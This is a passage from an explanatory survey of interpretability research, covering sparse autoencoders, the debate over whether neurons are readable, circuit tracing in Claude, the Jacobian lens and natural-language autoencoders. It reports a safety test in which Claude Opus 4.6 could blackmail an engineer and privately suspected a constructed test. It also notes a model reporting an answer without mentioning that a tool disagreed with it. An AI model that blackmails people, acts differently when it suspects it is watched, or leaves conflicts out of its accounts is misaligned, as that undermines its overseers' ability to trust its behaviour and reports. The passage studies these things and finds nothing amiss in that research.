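Researchers who accepted this stopped looking at neurons and tried to recover the directions. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In its standard form it computes

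h = max(0, W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D·h + b_D

Here x is a list of activations from the model, h is a much longer list, and x′ is an attempt to rebuild x from h. Each column of the matrix W_D is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and each number in h gives the strength of one of them. The researcher trains the SAE to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute values in h)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to set the strength of this penalty.

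An SAE that had found the three directions in the plane would turn the input (1, 0) into h = (1, 0, 0), which means "French and nothing else", and rebuild the input exactly from h. Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* used an SAE to split a one-layer model's activations into more features than the model had neurons. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened features related to the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in almost all of its answers.

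Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that SAEs reconstruct activations badly. When researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model typically became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying how features in different layers affect each other requires several SAEs at once, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

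Chris Potts of Stanford University sets out other problems in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a rap song he wrote attacking SAEs. One is that the SAE's objective does not determine a unique set of features. Suppose French and cooking are both active in the example above, so the stored point is A + B. An SAE can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 1 for French and 1 for cooking, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE has a spare dictionary entry, using it for "French cooking" reduces the penalty to λ. The SAE will therefore tend to learn a feature for French cooking, even though the network stored only the two separate features.

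Requiring fewer active features makes the dictionary easier to read but the rebuilding less accurate. Potts thinks researchers end up settling this trade-off by instinct. He estimates that retraining GemmaScope, the set of SAEs that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma models, would cost more than $200,000 in computing. On AxBench, a benchmark he helped create, SAEs were worse at steering a model's behaviour than telling the model what to do in the prompt.

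A more basic worry is that SAEs can produce sensible-looking features even when a network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) cites research in which SAEs and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A feature with a convincing label may similarly come from the method or from patterns in the input text. To rule this out, researchers have to run the same procedure on an untrained network and compare the results.

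By the end of 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in SAEs. Potts recounts that in December 2025 a group led by Neel Nanda argued that the plan to reverse-engineer large models completely had made too little progress. The group proposed smaller, practical goals instead. Potts was less sure, because the plan was very ambitious and researchers had given it only about four years.

### A hundred neurons for grammar

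In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to individual neurons to study how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to be "does" rather than "do", because its subject is "athlete", even though "managers" is closer.

The researchers scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the right form of the verb. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. They then measured how much of the preference was left:

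faithfulness = (m(kept neurons) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

Here m is the score the model gives the right verb minus the score it gives the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen neurons alone reproduce the preference in full. The researchers also averaged out the chosen neurons and left the others unchanged, to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control its behaviour. On this task, circuits made from neurons were as small as those made from SAE features, and finding them didn't require training a second network.

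Earlier comparisons favored SAEs over neurons partly because of what researchers measured. An MLP layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed list of weights, then adds up the resulting lists. Earlier work examined the entries of this sum, which mix the neurons' contributions. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of scoring the neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

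This is solid evidence about one grammatical choice in simple, made-up sentences, and the paper reports similar results for two Gemma models. It also shows that small groups of neurons can be enough to control a behaviour, but this doesn't establish that a person can say what each neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026), which came out the same month, still treats many neurons in three open models as polysemantic and uses AI agents to separate their meanings.

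### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata drew a much broader conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. He was previously at OpenAI, where he started the project that produced the 1.7% figure. In 2019 he and Chris Olah also found the circuit in InceptionV1 that first persuaded many people of superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread this evidence.

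In that circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure the theory requires. The cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation, since it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

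Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had made sense. He added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. After this, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated things.

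This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons of that network, but other designs may still pack features in the way Elhage and colleagues described. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, directions that combine many neurons explained the network better than single neurons did, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reasonably reply that AlexNet, which is even older than InceptionV1, has the same kind of fault.

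Cammarata studied the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in this model may do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

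Cammarata explains the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes sense of a combination that would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. On Cammarata's account, the things that share a neuron are informative about what the network has learned, whereas under superposition they need not be related.

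He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary. The figures depend on what counts as one job rather than two, and on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for stories of other voyages and for steam engines. Results from an early tool suggested that this neuron had unrelated jobs, but the neuron was often firing just before the word "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

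The 90% estimate is questionable because "related" can be interpreted loosely. People are good at finding connections between topics when they look for them, and they might find one like the V shape shared by cats and cars even between two things chosen at random. The estimate would be more convincing if raters judged real neurons mixed with random groups of topics, without knowing which were which.

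### Predicting when a neuron fires

Testing a description by prediction is stricter than finding a connection afterwards, because a description vague enough to fit anything can't be used to predict anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November 2026 technical paper by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, applied this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, neurons are grouped into experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token.

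The researchers first checked how many neurons matter for any one token. In each layer, the experts that the router selects for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

Small changes in loss can correspond to large differences in training computation, as Bushnaq said of SAEs. On the 2020 scaling curve for computation, which has an exponent of about 0.05, a 2.9% higher loss is equivalent to training with about 56% of the computation (1.029^(−20) ≈ 0.56). This conversion is crude because the exponent comes from much older models. Still, a reduction of a bit under half is smaller than the 90% or more that Bushnaq gave for a single SAE, though an SAE usually has to describe a layer with far fewer active units.

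Next the team grouped each neuron's firings by function, based on which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used the result, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic. *NeuronScope* also assumes that a neuron can have several meanings and tries to list them, so part of the disagreement between the older and newer views is about how many meanings a neuron can have and still be readable.

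AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
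- Agents used the description to write texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron fires for Colorado, a judge can rule out a random passage about tax law with only a rough idea of what the neuron responds to. A passage about Utah would be a harder test. The figure also means less when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of a thousand ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 51, and the neuron would fire in only one of them.

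The texts that the agents wrote are better evidence. Someone with a wrong idea of what a neuron detects would be unlikely to write a text that activates it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. But a description of only one of the things the neuron detects could be enough to write such a text.

The description works best for strong activations, which the team argue are also where neurons have most of their influence. Weak activations are harder to describe, and 92.2% of the activations together still account for the extra 2.9% of loss.

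### What a neuron adds

Most earlier work studied what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap look mainly at what a neuron does when it fires. They did this research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

When an MLP neuron fires on a token, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list that the transformer keeps for that token. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in a question about a password-cracking tool and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). The neuron seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

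Shone and Dunlap use this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons. One is that a single neuron often fires for several unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This helps someone examining a particular answer, because the neuron is usually doing only one thing there. The neuron may still do different things on other occasions, so the result is compatible with a fair amount of polysemanticity in the older sense.

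Another objection was that models seem to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, so researchers could not compare neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The remaining objection to reading individual neurons was that models spread a fact over many of them. Researchers found that they do, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read them.

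### The objections

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay drew a lot of attention. MIT Technology Review reported the reaction, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises its article. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

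Potts spoke in October, before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap had published, and he does not defend the view that neurons are hopeless to interpret. He is an academic adviser to Arora and Wu, and in his notes on SAEs he suggests a reason why neurons might have become more readable. Many language models now use gated MLP layers, in which one calculation determines whether a neuron is on and another determines how strongly. Some researchers had copied this design to build better SAEs. Potts suggests, as a personal opinion, that gating made the MLP layer itself rather like an SAE, which would reduce the need for a separate one.

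Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks. Arora and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, do not work for Goodfire and reached broadly similar conclusions, though they did not test the 90% estimate.

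Outsiders can repeat Goodfire's measurements because the company used models with published weights. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the result on weak activations in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

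| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per label, a person would need 33 days without a break to read the labels of all 286,000 neurons for one token.

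Goodfire's figure also looks less striking by comparison. The model it used has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When its neurons are included, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent specialization came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. A neuron that receives only similar tokens will seem specialized. They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

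These results are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Choosing between "does" and "do" is one small part of predicting a token, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions for whatever comes next. One decision may have a short explanation even when a full account of the token would be very long. But inneratom-ai measured only how many neurons a model needs, not whether each one is readable. The group has promised a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

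In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), questions the researchers' choice of texts. One purpose of looking inside models is to anticipate how they will behave in situations nobody has tried, but a label that fits ordinary web text may fail on gibberish, on prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells a researcher more than reading the prompt would.

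### Labels and connections

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be true. Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles whose main function a person can describe. Hilton's figure refers to how much of a model's inner workings people understand, and a list of functions is only a small part of that understanding.

The two-neuron network for "exactly one is on" shows why. Changing the −2 in its last line to −1 makes it compute "at least one is on" instead, but its hidden neurons keep the same labels. So someone with a perfect label for every hidden neuron could not tell which of the two networks they had without the weights that connect those neurons to the output.

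Anyone can read those weights in the small network, but in a language model, the weights between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons themselves. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, connected through a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. Their outputs must therefore overlap, like the three directions in the plane but on a much larger scale. As a result, a later neuron picks up a little of many signals that are irrelevant to what it computes.

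In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study interference weights in a one-layer transformer. These are connections that come from the overlap between features and either don't help the model's behaviour or make it worse. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, so a researcher who reads the weights as a wiring diagram would see a link that the model never uses. Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic, but they argue that interference would remain a problem even with a perfect set of features.

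In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors takes a position between the older view and Cammarata's. She believes that typical transformers compress features in something like superposition, but in the residual stream rather than in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. She also cites a method for breaking up a model's weights that found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

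This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. It allows for the readable neurons that Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap describe, but leaves the connections between those neurons as an open problem. Labels for MLP neurons also don't cover attention. To explain a whole answer, researchers have to trace how all these parts work together.

The neurons that nobody understands could be disproportionately important. If 3% of poles are unexplained, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain about six of them on average. A researcher studying grammar might not mind, but someone looking for a hidden behaviour would, because the part of the circuit they need to understand could be among those six.

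Incomplete labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons whose labels suggested harmful topics and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

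Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, has moved away from trying to account for a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident.

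## What have researchers found by tracing a model's computation?

Anthropic's interpretability team developed circuit tracing, a method for following a language model's computation from the prompt to the answer, before the team changed its priorities. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

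### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing starts by replacing a model's MLP layers with a more readable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, that is trained to imitate them. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing the input. This lets researchers follow the effect of one feature on another without going through the original neurons. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

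The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between its MLP outputs and the transcoder's, and add this difference as unlabeled "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the original model's values. After these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt.

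With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's input is the sum of all the contributions to it, and the feature becomes active if this sum passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that makes the model more likely to produce "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5 and receives these contributions (the numbers are invented):

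from "Texas": 4 × 0.5 = 2

from "say a capital": 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

from error nodes: 0.3

total: 3.5

The feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.5, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.3, so the feature would be inactive in either case.

A program calculates how much the active features contribute to one another and draws the result as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

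The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model, Haiku, might work differently. The researchers therefore finish by suppressing or adding a group of features in Haiku and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

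The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a direct connection.

The experiments supported the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model produced words that were not capitals.

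They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt and California was not.

### Adding and rhyming

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two paths at the same time. One worked out roughly how large the answer was, and arrived at "near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, and had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. (When the researchers asked the model how it got there, it described carrying the 1.)

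The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the feature's label than a single sum could give, because the label correctly predicted the effect of a change in a very different text.

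The same computation may have other good descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how models represent numbers and found patterns consistent with the clock method that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. The two paths in Haiku look like a coarse and a fine version of that method. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

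The result on rhyme surprised the researchers more. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end, because a language model produces one token at a time.

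When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it is less clear how often it does so, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

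### What a traced circuit proves

The swap from Texas to California proves that the Texas features help cause the answer to that prompt, but not that the graph contains every cause or that the model uses the same steps on other prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from that quarter. They call these cases "existence proofs". Even in these cases, they write, the account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

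The error nodes give some idea of what is missing. The Haiku transcoder left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5%, yet the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the original only half of the time, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with at most 80% confidence. Errors in one layer affect the next, so fairly modest errors in each layer can add up to a different answer.

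The errors are also worst where a safety researcher might most want an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular words, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". It attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" had come before it, but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding them to the graphs.

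Some of these experiments are weaker tests of the graph than they may seem, because the method guarantees that effects in earlier layers will agree with it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared the effects, which were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially over many layers.

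A graph also applies to only one prompt. To see whether the same features are active across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so a feature for saying "during" found by tracing one prompt would have been inactive on at least one of the others.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside the residual stream for representations of words that a model could go on to say. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. For each layer, they calculate

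J = average of (change in the final state) / (small change in the state at this layer)

The final state is the residual stream after the last layer, at the current token or any later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The researchers then multiply the state at the chosen layer by J and convert the result into scores for words, the same way the model does at its last layer.

A change in the state may make "eight" more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels such effects, leaving a general tendency to produce a word if a suitable context comes up.

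Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the model's state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, this replacement method produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5.

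The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers exchanged the intermediate word and the answer at different depths. Exchanging the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

About 25 of these word directions are active at once. Together they make up the part of the state that the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations (how much they differ from one place in a text to another), and its share varies by layer. For the representations of single concepts, the median share was 6–7%.

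Without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concepts in two-step prompts. They then split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, but much of the reasoning on these prompts depended on it.

| Part of the representation exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
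|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 28% |
| Outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the larger part works mainly by altering the J-space in later layers.

The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on the two-step prompts fell to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

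Some information affects the output without going through the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

The lens works less well as a general account of how models reason. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Exchanging countries mostly worked, but exchanging number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them within it in a form the lens does not detect. The basic lens also covers only concepts whose names are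 a single token.

The word "workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not settle the question.

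### Turning activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted whole sentences. They trained two copies of a language model together. One receives a list of activations and writes a description of it, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

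variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The fully trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers had first taught the two copies to work with summaries of the text the model was reading, and that alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. A fair part of the score can therefore come from describing the text, without describing what the model does with it.

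The training doesn't require a description to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the descriptions were true. On five tests where they knew what the activations should contain, the descriptions became more accurate over training, though sometimes only slightly. On one, a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

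They also edited descriptions and used the second copy to turn the edits into changes in the model. In the carrot poem, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrot to cheese and "habit" to "house", then added the resulting difference to Opus 4.6's activations. The model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some lines were odd.

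Other evidence for the descriptions came from outside the method. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, often before anything in the text suggested it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

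Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. Many make false claims about the model's input text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean royal records might name a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred over several tokens.

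A claim about what the model has inferred is harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can read. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". There is no record to check that phrase against, so the researchers varied how realistic such scenarios were. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion less often when the scenarios were more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare groups of transcripts, but gives less reason to trust any one sentence.

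### Models trained to be readable

All these methods analyze a network after training, but OpenAI has also tried training networks that are easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

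The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks with the same loss.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The researchers could explain every connection, which nobody can do for the Dallas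 prompt.

A second circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. For example, a list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit predicts only one closing bracket.

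Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a simple list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. A list of labels for neurons doesn't provide this kind of prediction about unusual inputs.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. On the 2020 scaling curve for computation, a sparse model given the same amount of computation as a dense one would have a loss roughly 26% to 41% higher (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26 and 1,000^0.05 ≈ 1.41). This conversion is rough, but it may explain why Gao and colleagues do not expect to build leading models this way. They also had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights,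 and each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day.

A more practical use may be to train a small sparse model as a guide to a dense one. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues linked the two with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type.

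*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

### Teaching people what a network has learned

Some networks are better than any person at their task, and researchers have asked whether people can learn from them. With a simpler task such as closing brackets, programmers learn nothing new about brackets from a readable circuit.

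In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. For each one, they collected chess positions that illustrated it, along with AlphaZero's moves.

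Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best moves in some of the positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
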